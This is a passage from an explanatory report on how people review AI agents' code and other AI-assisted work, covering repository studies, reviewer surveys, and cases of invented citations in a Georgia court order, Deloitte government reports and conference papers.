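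Reviewers also asked agents fewer questions. Among the comments people used to open a conversation, 31 percent of those on human code asked for an explanation, compared with 17 percent of those on agents' code. The share that made a suggestion without asking a question or pointing out a weakness was 11.7 percent for human code and 32.6 percent for agents' code. Reviewers may have learned that questioning an agent is less useful than questioning a colleague, or the agents' changes may have needed less explanation.

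Of the conversations about people's code, 47.6 percent led to a related change in the merged code without any further exchange between a person and an AI agent. For agents' code, the figure was 17.5 percent. Many of the other conversations continued, and some of those led to a change later, so the lower figure doesn't mean that agents ignored most comments. Zhong and colleagues also count a conversation as leading to no change if the project never merged the request. The samples differ greatly in size, with 6,519 conversations in which people reviewed agents' code and 116,874 in which they reviewed people's. The study identifies agents by the account that opened the request, so code that an agent wrote and a person submitted counts as the person's.

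### Acceptance and revision

Developers who use agents may differ from those who don't, so *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared work from the same people. It matched 567 pull requests that developers had made with the agent Claude Code in early 2025 to 567 that the same developers had submitted to the same projects without it.

| | With the agent | Without the agent |
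|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged requests that went in unrevised | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |

Only the difference in acceptance is larger than chance would easily explain. Requests that needed revision took a median of two further commits (saved sets of changes) in both groups. Reviewers therefore seem to have treated these developers much the same whether they used the agent or wrote the code themselves.

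The lower acceptance rate is weak evidence of lower quality. Of the 92 rejected agent requests, 59 were closed without explanation, and five existed only to trigger automated checks. The tasks also differed. Among the merged requests that the researchers classified, 18.8 percent of the agent requests involved tests, compared with 4.5 percent of the human ones.

Similar amounts of revision could mean that the agent's work and people's work were equally good, or that reviewers read both equally lightly. Someone did find faults in the agent's work, because 102 of its 475 merged requests received a bug fix before merging. But Watanabe and colleagues didn't classify the revisions to the human-written requests, so there is no human figure to compare. They also counted every commit after the first as a revision, including any the developer made before a reviewer looked.

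In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) modelled the outcomes of 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics were the dominant influence on merging, for both agents' and people's requests. A simple comparison of acceptance rates may therefore mostly reflect differences between the people submitting the requests.

Newcomers may get less scrutiny when they use AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects approved AI-assisted work faster, and with less scrutiny, from people with little ownership of the code than from core members. For work without AI, people without ownership waited longer. Reviewers usually check newcomers more closely, though lighter review might be sensible if newcomers used AI mainly for small tasks.

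### A company that doubled its output

Public projects can leave a pull request waiting for months, while a company has customers and deadlines. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

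Developers at the company opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored. He and colleagues attributed a rise of about 1.46 times to AI after comparing developers with their own earlier output and allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Reviewers had to deal with all the extra work, whatever the cause.

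Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average reviewer had about twice as many requests. The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

The share of requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a person reviewed with at least one written comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Applied to the growth in volume, those shares give approximately these numbers for every 100 requests the company used to handle:

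| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 145 |
| No human review | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but on a smaller share of the total. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Which of these matters more depends on whether the harm comes from the rate of escaped errors or their total number.

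The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of requests they approved without comment roughly doubled. This would happen if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved the rest without it, or if more of the changes were so straightforward that reviewers had nothing to add.

Automated review filled much of the gap. The share of requests that AI reviewers examined rose from about 19 percent to about 84 percent by the end of the period. Late in the period, the company also began to route some requests through AI review and automatic approval. Even if such reviews are good, no colleague learns how a change works when only an AI system reviews it.

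AI-authored requests took about 20 percent longer than others to go from first human review to merging, even when He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Human reviewers left about 9 percent more comments on them but didn't ask for more rounds of revision. The extra 20 percent is elapsed time, including nights and time spent on other work, so it doesn't show that reviewers spent longer reading.

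Changes that received careful review also took longer to merge. Before the surge, one in ten changes that received a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times improved in 2026 because more changes skipped careful review.

At this company, the old review procedure became mostly a formality. Developers still opened pull requests and most still got an approval, but the typical request was less likely to get a comment from a colleague. The company supplied AI tools without a spending limit and had set a public target for output, so its reviewers probably faced more pressure than most. A team that adds agents without tripling its volume may not have this problem.

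### Silent approvals

A reviewer can read a change without commenting on it. Duma and colleagues couldn't identify such reviewers from their data, so they had to count requests without comments as unreviewed. The company's records show that before the surge, a person reviewed 89 percent of requests but commented on only 39 percent. Counting only comments would have suggested that 61 percent had no human review, when the true figure was 11 percent.

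The opposite mistake is to assume that every approval means the reviewer read the code. At the shop, the record would be the same whether the reviewer studied all 140 lines or saw eleven passing tests and clicked "approve."

It is also unclear who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that 40.1 percent of agents' requests were examined only by the developer who had given the agent its task, while the corresponding figure for people's requests was 21.5 percent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author checking her own work. Counting her as the author seems better where the danger is a misunderstanding of the task, since she would bring the same misunderstanding to the review.

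Agarwal and colleagues also followed public projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the share for humans' requests, about 14 percent. Review in these projects seemed to be returning to normal while it was declining at He and colleagues' company. The public trend may partly reflect a change in who used agents, for instance if early users worked alone and later ones belonged to teams with review rules.

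They contrast this trend with Yu and colleagues' finding that individual reviewers of agents' work approved more and commented less over time. Both could be true, because a project can start requiring review of every agent request while its reviewers become less thorough.

Findings differ on whether agents' pull requests get more comments than people's. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' requests, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found more comments for four of the five agents it examined. Automated comments can inflate these counts unless researchers remove them.

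*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that people's review comments per line have declined in leading open-source AI projects as output has grown. This rate can fall simply because the code is longer, even if no reviewer does less than before. Three comments on the junior's 30-line discount rule come to one per ten lines, while three on the agent's 140 lines come to one per 47. Still, reviewers who do the same amount of work on longer code probably examine each line less.

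Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it, without AI help in composing their answers. This would directly test whether those people understand the work, which comments and approvals don't record. If they would fail on a quarter of the company's contributions, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 percent chance of exposing at least one failure. The proposal is meant for companies that develop the most advanced AI.

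### Low revert rates and undiscovered errors

If thinner review let many more errors through, the damage should appear after merging. He and colleagues found no sudden deterioration. The company merged 91 percent of its pull requests before and 85 percent at the end, a small decline that they describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

The merge rate is poor evidence of quality because reviewers decide what to merge. If they become more lenient, the rate can stay the same while the code gets worse. Reverts are better evidence, but they only capture errors that someone notices and fixes by undoing the whole change. If 4 percent of merged changes contain an error and colleagues notice half of them within a month, they find errors in 2 percent of changes. If the error rate doubles to 8 percent but they notice only a quarter, they still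 find errors in 2 percent. Colleagues could plausibly notice a smaller share of errors when fewer people have read the code. Users may not report them either. If an error gives a shop's customers €11 too much off, they have little reason to complain, and the programmer who eventually finds it may add a line to fix it without reverting anything.

He and colleagues also checked for later repairs. Within a week of submitting an AI-authored change, developers opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also opened a request for a new feature 4.8 points more often, which suggests that they were busier overall. The researchers couldn't see which files each fix changed, so they couldn't tell whether it repaired the AI-authored change or much older code.

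Evidence from public projects is mixed on how agents' code fares after it is merged. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which covers 37,623 pull requests by five agents and a matched group of people, found that projects reverted 6.1 percent of those from OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for people's. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports Rahman and Shihab's finding that developers modify agents' code less often than people's, but that when they do, they are more often correcting it than adapting it to new needs.

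Codex shows why it is hard to link light review to defects. Its pull requests get fewer comments than other agents' and merge faster, yet its revert rate is low. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* suggests that developers may give Codex simpler and better-defined tasks, which would need less discussion and go wrong less often, so the low revert rate doesn't establish that light review is harmless. Reviewers also spend more time on changes that look risky, so carefully reviewed changes can have more defects even when the review prevented some.

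None of these records links how thoroughly people reviewed an agent's change to the defects later found in it while accounting for the difficulty of the task. A company that approves some changes automatically could get closer to an answer by having experienced staff carefully read a random sample of them. If they found errors in 10 of 200 changes, such readers would probably find errors in between 2 and 9 percent of all the automatically approved changes. The true error rate would be higher, since even careful readers miss some errors.

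## What reviewers say they do

Repository records show that a reviewer approved a change, but not how much the reviewer trusted it or what convinced them. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries to find out. They recruited through LinkedIn and by emailing developers on public projects, including people who had commented on pull requests in projects that use agents. Almost half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 pull requests written mainly by AI. Each respondent answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and those generated by AI.

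### Less trust and different evidence

Nearly two thirds (64.9 percent) said they start with less trust in an AI-generated request than in a person's, while 24.3 percent trust both equally and 10.9 percent trust the AI's more. When the researchers asked about evidence directly, 61.1 percent said they require more of it before approving AI-generated work. The other answers show what kind of evidence they want:

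| Share of respondents | People's requests | AI-generated requests |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If doubt remains, ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| If doubt remains, approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
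| If doubt remains, block approval | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Pause the review if tests are missing or weak | 47.7% | 46.9% |
| Pause the review if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

The questions about doubt described a part of the change that was probably right but that the reviewer did not have time to verify.

These averages don't show that half of the respondents gave the same main reason for approving both kinds of request. To check difficult logic, respondents chose about three methods for each kind of code, but the methods differed. For a person's code, 52.6 percent sometimes rely on the author's reasoning, while only 15.0 percent will trust an AI's output because the tests pass. More of them run or inspect the tests for AI-generated code than for a person's (65.0 percent against 52.1), and more rewrite part of the logic themselves (20.5 percent against 11.1).

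Respondents also ranked eight activities by how much time they take. For AI-generated requests, running the code moved up about one place, working out the purpose from the description moved down one, and writing feedback also moved down. The rankings are relative, so they don't show that these reviews take longer. Writing less feedback matters little if only an agent would read it, but a junior colleague who submitted the request loses some of the teaching she used to get from review.

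A reviewer who relies on his own reasoning doesn't depend on tests that may share the agent's mistake. At the shop, though, this works only if he thinks of gift cards as a critical case. Of the 158 respondents who described AI-generated work as harder to approve, 40.5 percent mentioned missing project context or business rules, and 29.1 percent mentioned plausible code that turns out to be wrong.

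### Evidence that nobody answers for

Rahman and colleagues call the difficulty an evidence-ownership problem, meaning that a reviewer needs to know who can substantiate the claims behind a change, as well as whether evidence for them exists. A passing test is evidence, and in their sense someone owns it if she can explain why the test's expected answer is right and will take responsibility if it isn't.

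This explains why survey respondents said they use tests more when they check AI-generated code, but accept tests less often as a sufficient reason to approve it. Running the shop's eleven tests helps a reviewer explore the agent's discount rule, but the test that expects €99 can't justify approval until someone who knows the gift-card policy confirms that €99 is the right price.

The person who prompted the agent can only partly take the place of a human author. Although 57.5 percent of respondents said the prompter's expertise affects their trust, only 50.0 percent would ask the prompter to clarify difficult logic, compared with 70.9 percent who would ask a human author. Respondents may expect that the prompter can't explain code she didn't write.

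A named maintainer doesn't seem to be enough for reviewers. Respondents chose the two kinds of information they would most like to have before a review. About 13 percent chose a named maintainer, both for people's requests and for AI-generated ones. But the share who wanted a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" rose from 16.3 percent for people's requests to 33.9 percent for AI-generated ones. The share who wanted to know which parts were generated and which were edited by hand rose from 11.7 to 35.6 percent.

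Someone could also write such a statement without having read the code, and the survey can't show whether the statement would help reviewers find errors. The survey also doesn't show that AI-generated tests are worse than tests written by people. Rahman and colleagues base evidence ownership, which they present as a design principle, on what respondents said they want, and nobody has tested the principle yet.

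### Changes that pass their tests

The same researchers report further answers in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. They asked how willing respondents would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation, assuming that it had passed the automated tests. These shares answered "likely" or "very likely":

| Kind of change | By a person | By AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clean-up | 86.2% | 73.6% |
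| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Additional tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several operations at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Login and security code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. For example, if the shop's website and phone app calculate prices separately, a programmer might replace the two calculations with one. The tests can confirm that prices stay the same only in the cases they cover. For the rest, the reviewer relies on the author's understanding of the old code, and respondents seem much less willing to rely on an AI's. They have some reason for caution, since *Merged, Not Measured* found untested side effects in agents' speed fixes.

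Few respondents would accept a riskier change from anyone without an explanation, so the figures for AI could only be slightly lower than those for people. The small gaps for these changes therefore don't mean that respondents trust AI almost as much as they trust people.

The two papers almost certainly describe the same respondents. Both report 261 initial responses, the same numbers of exclusions for the same reasons, and a final sample of 239 people, including 47 from the United States and 37 from Canada. Their findings agree largely because they come from one survey, so they don't independently confirm each other.

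Respondents always answered about people first and AI second, which may also have exaggerated the differences. Someone who has just rated a colleague's refactoring may rate the AI's lower because the pairing invites a contrast. The AI version of the willingness question also put more emphasis on human explanation. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* therefore treats the gaps in willingness as upper bounds on the effect of authorship alone. Asking half of the respondents about AI first would have let the researchers measure how much the order mattered.

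The order can't have pushed every answer towards suspicion, because respondents were about equally likely to pause over missing tests in both cases, and 78.2 percent gave the same rating for security code. But respondents may also have pictured different work in each case. A reviewer whose AI-generated requests are usually long and come from strangers will base their answers partly on the length and the unfamiliar author. That could help explain why Singh and colleagues found no clear effect on developers' decisions in their experiment with labels.

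### What supervising an agent involves

Review is only part of supervising an agent. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents for up to about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervise. They had first seen an older model of how people supervise machines such as autopilots, which may have influenced the diagrams. From the diagrams and recordings, the researchers derived seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand, and updating lasting guidance. They didn't study anyone supervising a junior colleague, so the comparisons below rest on how such supervision usually works.

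**Planning.** The plan also serves as the agent's instructions, so developers write down the goal, the limits and what counts as success. One developer on Reddit described listing the files the agent may change. Others have the agent interview them until it has no more questions. A junior colleague can usually start from a shorter request, because she knows the business and can ask as she goes. In an interview, the agent could raise the gift-card question before writing any code, if it recognises that there is a choice to make.

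**Monitoring and waiting.** Some developers read the agent's reasoning as it works and stop it when it goes wrong. Others leave it running, and one participant said he sometimes watched YouTube while waiting. Senior developers rarely watch junior colleagues write code, but they talk to them during the work. An agent that finishes in six minutes leaves little time for that.

Participants read the code, ran tests and tried out the new feature, often in several rounds, much as they might with a junior's work. One described looking for differences between what they had intended and what the agent produced, because a plan can't capture everything and the agent's guesses only become visible during review. Another often realised only after seeing the result that the instructions had left something out. Reviewing a junior's work reveals such omissions too, but the junior may already have asked about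 some of them.

**Correcting.** Developers either told the agent what to change or fixed the code themselves when that was quicker. A senior developer who rewrites a junior's line saves a few minutes but deprives the junior of practice, which is not a concern with an agent.

Some developers make a correction last beyond the current task by adding it to an instruction file or turning it into an automatic check, though participants didn't always do this after a task. One developer on Reddit preferred automatic checks because an agent can stop following written guidance as its context window fills up. A junior colleague remembers many corrections without anyone maintaining a file.

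Park and colleagues then applied these stages to 102 Reddit discussions. In an initial sample of 30, they marked 1,114 passages, of which 366 concerned reviewing, 230 updating guidance, 204 planning and only 40 fixing code by hand. These counts reflect what developers write about rather than how they spend their time, and the researchers had selected discussions with many passages about supervision. Some developers reported that careful planning reduced later corrections, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

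### What junior developers say about learning and checking

A junior colleague's pull request may contain a lot of AI-generated code. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026), 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil said they mainly use AI where they can check the result. They give it page layouts, routine data operations and automated tests, but tend to handle business rules and decisions about system structure themselves. On a financial project, one participant let AI write a business rule that he didn't fully understand. The client noticed an error, and the team had to reverse operations.

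Participants may be less cautious in practice than their rule requires. They also said AI lets them finish tasks in languages they haven't mastered and use libraries new to them, where they would have trouble checking the result. Nearly all agreed that AI makes people dependent, though nearly all denied that this had happened to them.

Most of the 13 participants thought they learned less deeply with AI. One said its answers were easier to forget than what he would learn by making a mistake and searching for the cause. Others tried to protect their learning by refusing to use code they didn't understand or by practising without AI. Bastos and Ribeiro describe a "formative paradox" in which newcomers now need the judgement to evaluate code, but AI takes over some of the work that would develop it. This reading is plausible, but it is based on participants' accounts, not on a measurement of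 their skill. Some participants came from the researcher's own contacts, and one researcher did the analysis.

In 12 of the 13 interviews, juniors' questions to senior colleagues had changed. Juniors now ask less about how to write something and more about whether it fits the company's rules or the system's design. These questions are a better use of a senior's time, but seniors could also tell from the old ones what a junior didn't understand. Bastos and Ribeiro suggest that mentors may now have to ask about the basics themselves.

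Of the 195 respondents to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* who gave usable descriptions of how they communicate, 27.7 percent said that they teach less and become more businesslike when a request comes from AI. This saves effort when nobody would learn from the explanation, but a junior who relies on AI because she doesn't understand the system may need the explanation most. If a newcomer's request looked like careless AI output, 55.6 percent of respondents would ask her to show that she understands it before they review it. Her answer would at least show whether she needs help.

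### Why stated caution and recorded review differ

Most reviewers say they are more careful with AI-generated work. But in the shared repositories that Duma and colleagues studied, people alone reviewed only 5.7 percent of agents' requests, and the share of requests that a person helped review was about the same for agents as for people. These records show no sign of the extra human attention that the survey suggests.

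One likely reason is that the survey counts people, while repository studies count requests. Suppose nine careful developers each review five agent requests a month, and a tenth merges 155 without reading them. Ninety percent of the developers are careful, but only 22.5 percent of the requests (45 of 200) get a review. Rahman and colleagues also recruited many respondents from established projects, and chose one group because its members had written review comments. The repository studies include solo developers who never review anyone's work and would have had little reason to answer the survey.

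The survey also asked what respondents would do if they couldn't resolve a doubt, a situation that may seldom arise because reviewers who skim may not have any doubts. If such doubts arose in 5 percent of requests and reviewers acted as the survey suggests, they would block about two in every 100 AI-generated requests and one in every 100 written by people. That difference would be easy to miss in the records.

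Some records also miss careful reviewers who approve without a comment. Caution can even reduce the number of recorded reviews, because 64.9 percent of respondents said a vague AI-generated description makes them more likely to postpone or skip a review. But Agarwal and colleagues found that public projects merged many agents' requests without human review in mid-2025, and postponing a review can't explain those merges.

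Reviewers may believe that AI-generated code needs more evidence but be too busy to act on that belief. In the survey, 77.8 percent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-generated ones became common. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of requests reviewed by a person fell as volume tripled.

People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are, as the juniors' remarks about dependence suggest. But they don't always overstate their care. In the eye-tracking experiment, most participants said they had applied the same criteria to all the code, although on average participants spent longer on passages labelled as AI-generated.

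For public projects, the difference in populations probably explains much of the gap. At a busy company, workload seems the more likely cause. The survey was anonymous, so Rahman and colleagues couldn't compare respondents' answers with their review histories. A company could make that comparison by asking its reviewers what they checked in their last ten approvals, then looking at how long each request was open on their screens and whether they ran the code.

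## Cases from law, consulting and research

Surveys and repository records cover thousands of reviews but leave out most of what happened in each one. A documented case follows a single piece of work from its producer, past the people who should have checked it, to whoever found the mistake. It can show one way an error can get past review, but not how often that happens, because nobody knows how many similar documents were sound or how many contain undiscovered mistakes. It also can't show whether the same reviewers would have caught a junior colleague's error.

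The best-known cases also overrepresent invented sources, probably because it is easy to prove that a cited court case doesn't exist. A consultant's poor judgement may do more harm, but it rarely makes the news because the firm can defend it as a matter of opinion.

### Failed review and absent review

When an error goes uncaught, either someone examined the work and missed the error, or nobody examined the work. The shop's reviewer might study the discount rule without thinking of gift cards, or he might approve the rule unread. A reviewer can also examine most of the work but skip the part that is wrong, for example by reading all the code but not the tests.

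A reviewer who looked and missed the error needs more time, more knowledge or a better method. If he never opened the file, none of these helps, and his employer has to find out why he didn't and whether the procedure required him to.

### A court order that relied on non-existent cases

*Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a ruling of the Court of Appeals of Georgia, describes how two invented cases got into a judge's order. Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022. He notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, which means printing a notice instead of delivering the papers to her, and the trial court granted the divorce that July. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court in October 2023 to reopen the case, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her.

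Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response with seven bogus citations, two of them to cases that don't exist. After a hearing, the trial court refused to reopen the divorce. Lynch appears to have drafted the court's order, which relied on the same two cases. American judges often have the winning side's lawyer draft the order, so the judge's reading before signing is the last review.

Shahid exposed the mistake by appealing and pointing out that the two cases were fictitious. Lynch's brief in reply ignored the point. Of its 15 case citations, 11 were either invented or irrelevant to the claim they were meant to support. One of the invented cases was cited to support a request for legal fees. The appeals court cancelled the order, directed the trial court to hold a new hearing, and imposed a $2,500 penalty on Lynch, the most its rules allowed.

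Lynch cited more invented cases after her opponent had complained about the first two, so it seems unlikely that anyone looked up the citations before filing. It is harder to tell whether the judge read the order closely and found it plausible or signed it without reading it. The appeals court doesn't hear evidence, and it made no finding about how the cases got into the order.

It also made no finding that AI was involved, writing that it could "only speculate" about this. As one clue, it noted that 73 percent of the brief's citations were bogus, which it considered consistent with research on older chatbots. This is weak evidence, because the research measured wrong answers to questions about court rulings, not bogus citations in briefs. The case therefore shows that non-existent authorities got past a lawyer and a trial court, but it is less certain that AI produced them.

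Shahid's side had a strong motive to check the order, which a colleague reading a draft usually lacks. The kind of error also helped her. There was no transcript of the hearing, and without one an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The two non-existent cases in the order were enough to overcome that presumption. If the judge had instead misjudged the evidence about Esaam's search for his wife, Shahid might have been unable to prove it.

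A junior lawyer would rarely make up a case, but she might cite a real one for something it doesn't establish. The court counted citations of that kind among Lynch's 11 faulty ones. A judge who doesn't look up the cases cited in an order will miss both kinds of error.

### What the legal analogy settles

Lawyers already had rules about their responsibility for other people's work. Formal Opinion 512, issued by the American Bar Association's ethics committee in July 2024, explains how those rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own rules, though most base them on the Association's.

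Two of the rules concern supervision. Rule 5.1 requires lawyers who manage a firm or supervise other lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that those lawyers meet their professional duties. Rule 5.3 imposes a similar duty towards assistants who aren't lawyers, such as paralegals. The committee concluded that managers must set clear policies on using AI, and that supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and staff use it in keeping with those duties. Staff also need training in what the tools can do and where they go wrong.

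Strictly, these rules govern the people who use an AI tool. Lawyers extend the analogy to the tool itself when they treat its draft like a paralegal's, which a lawyer must check before relying on it. The main benefit is that a person always remains responsible, because a lawyer can't escape responsibility by blaming the software or a paralegal. The Georgia court could penalise Lynch under its own rule on frivolous filings without knowing who or what had produced the citations.

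Taken literally, though, the analogy would make her responsible for too little. Rule 5.1 makes a partner responsible for an associate's breach only if she ordered or approved it, or knew about it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. That makes sense because associates have their own licences and duties. An AI agent has neither, so if the partner's responsibility were limited in the same way, nobody would answer for some errors. The committee avoided this gap by also applying the lawyer's direct duties of competence and of honesty towards the court. She must review the AI's output, including its citations, and correct the errors before filing anything.

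For other work, the committee wrote that how much checking is enough depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has first checked the AI's summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate. The committee didn't say how large that set should be. If she checked 30 contracts and found no mistakes, she could rule out error rates above about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Almost 100 of 1,000 summaries could still be faulty. That may be acceptable in a first look at a company's leases, but not in a search for the one clause that could stop a merger.

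### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system worked as intended. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long and cost A$440,000.

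On 22 August, a journalist sent the department a list of errors. Deloitte had cited two books by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford that didn't exist, one of them on five pages. An article by a second scholar didn't seem to exist either. Deloitte had cited a real article by a third scholar under the wrong title, and the journalist questioned whether it supported Deloitte's point.

The journalist's source was Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University. According to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, he knew at once that something was wrong with one of the books, because he had never heard of it and its title suggested a subject outside Crawford's field. He found up to 20 errors. An invented quotation from a federal judge worried him most, since the government would rely on the report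 to understand whether it was following the law.

According to letters that the department later released, Deloitte had asked to use AI to analyse computer code, and the department had agreed after assessing the reasons. Deloitte's staff also used AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, which the firm called publishing-related jobs. Completing a citation means supplying a missing author, title or page number, and an AI model can make these up. The errors probably came from this work, which looked clerical, rather than from the code analysis that the department had assessed.

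By Deloitte's account, this was a failed review. The firm told the Department of Finance that staff had reviewed the AI's output before using it, and had corrected some errors but missed others. Nobody outside the firm seems to have confirmed this. Deloitte also wrote that its training stressed reviewing all output against source materials. A reviewer who looked for Crawford's book would have discovered that it didn't exist. So even if someone read the footnotes, most likely nobody checked this one against its source.

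Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor, told CFO Dive that such work must be reviewed "as if it were prepared by an intern or new hire". Whether that would have helped depends on how a firm reviews its interns' work. A manager who opens every source an intern cites would have caught the invented books, but one who corrects the punctuation and trusts that the titles are real would have missed them. Trusting the titles used to be fairly safe, because an intern who needs another source will usually look in a library catalogue, which lists real books.

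The department also complained that Deloitte's staff had apologised for the errors without saying that AI was the cause. The firm acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the fee. Paoli (2025) reported in October that Deloitte would pay a partial refund.

### Correcting the corrections

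Deloitte then had the report reviewed again, this time under the direction of its chief risk officer. On 26 September 2025, it delivered a new version with corrected references and a revised summary of the court case. It confirmed that its findings and recommendations hadn't changed.

Rudge noticed that in some places Deloitte had replaced an invented reference with five or more new ones. Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report* quotes him as saying this suggests that the original claims weren't based on any particular source. That is a reasonable suspicion, though Deloitte may have added extra references out of caution. The main findings may also have come from examining the department's rules and software, not from academic literature. In that case the recommendations could still hold without the references, but it would be unclear why the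 report had included them.

After the second review, the corrected report was itself replaced on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The notice doesn't list the corrections, so they may be trivial. But a firm that knew about the problem, had its reputation at stake and put a senior executive in charge still produced a document that needed correcting.

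### A similar report in Western Australia

In October 2026, the government of Western Australia complained about another Deloitte report, on a possible merger of three universities. The report's errors included fake references and wrong sums, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Revise and resubmit* (Times Higher Education, 2026) credited "internet sleuths" with finding the errors.

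Some totals in the report were wrong by hundreds of millions of dollars. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which summarises an article in the Guardian, gives two examples. In one scenario, the report gave the total of A$514 million and A$145 million in costs as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. In another, it gave the total of A$396 million and A$116 million as A$823 million instead of A$512 million. One web link also contained a trace of ChatGPT, and the report repeatedly used a name that Curtin University had dropped in 2010.

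Deloitte disclosed in this report that it used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. None of those tasks involves adding up costs, so the wrong totals may have been a person's mistake, such as pasting in figures from an earlier draft. Anyone with a calculator could have found the errors, whether a person or the AI made them. Deloitte had told the client that AI had helped, but outsiders still found the errors. Without an account of who checked the report at Deloitte or in the government, readers cannot tell whether review failed or never took place.

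Western Australia's government demanded the whole A$166,000 fee back. It then suspended Deloitte from most state government work for three months, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*, relaying an ABC News report. A suspension puts far more money at stake than one fee, so it gives a firm a better reason to pay for careful checking. But like any penalty for errors in delivered work, it only covers errors that somebody finds. Deloitte said in this case too that the errors didn't affect its conclusions, and a reader can check a sum far more easily than the model behind it.

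### Invented references in accepted papers

Researchers reviewing papers have also let invented sources through. Naito cites a count of papers accepted in 2025 at two leading conferences, NeurIPS for machine learning and USENIX Security for computer security. About one in twenty had at least two references that were probably invented. Some may have been real, because people also garble titles and misspell names, and a badly garbled reference can look like an invented one. Requiring two per paper reduces the risk of counting a paper by mistake, but it leaves out papers with only one.

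The reviewers may have assessed the arguments well and done what the conference asked of them. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line. Looking up each reference would have caught the invented ones, but it is probably not part of the job. Skipping that check mattered less when authors typed in references to papers they had at least seen.

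In other cases, a human may not have written the review at all. Naito also cites an estimate that AI alone wrote 21 percent of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference. If each paper had four reviews and the AI-written ones were spread at random, about six in ten papers would have received at least one. Almost every paper would still have had a human reviewer, but many would have had fewer than the editors thought.

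Invented references in accepted papers are a new kind of error, but peer review was already unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

### Two research papers that experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues also describe a review that worked. To test whether an agent could carry out a whole research project, they found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS but not yet made them public. One group had studied how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other had looked for a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was meant for.

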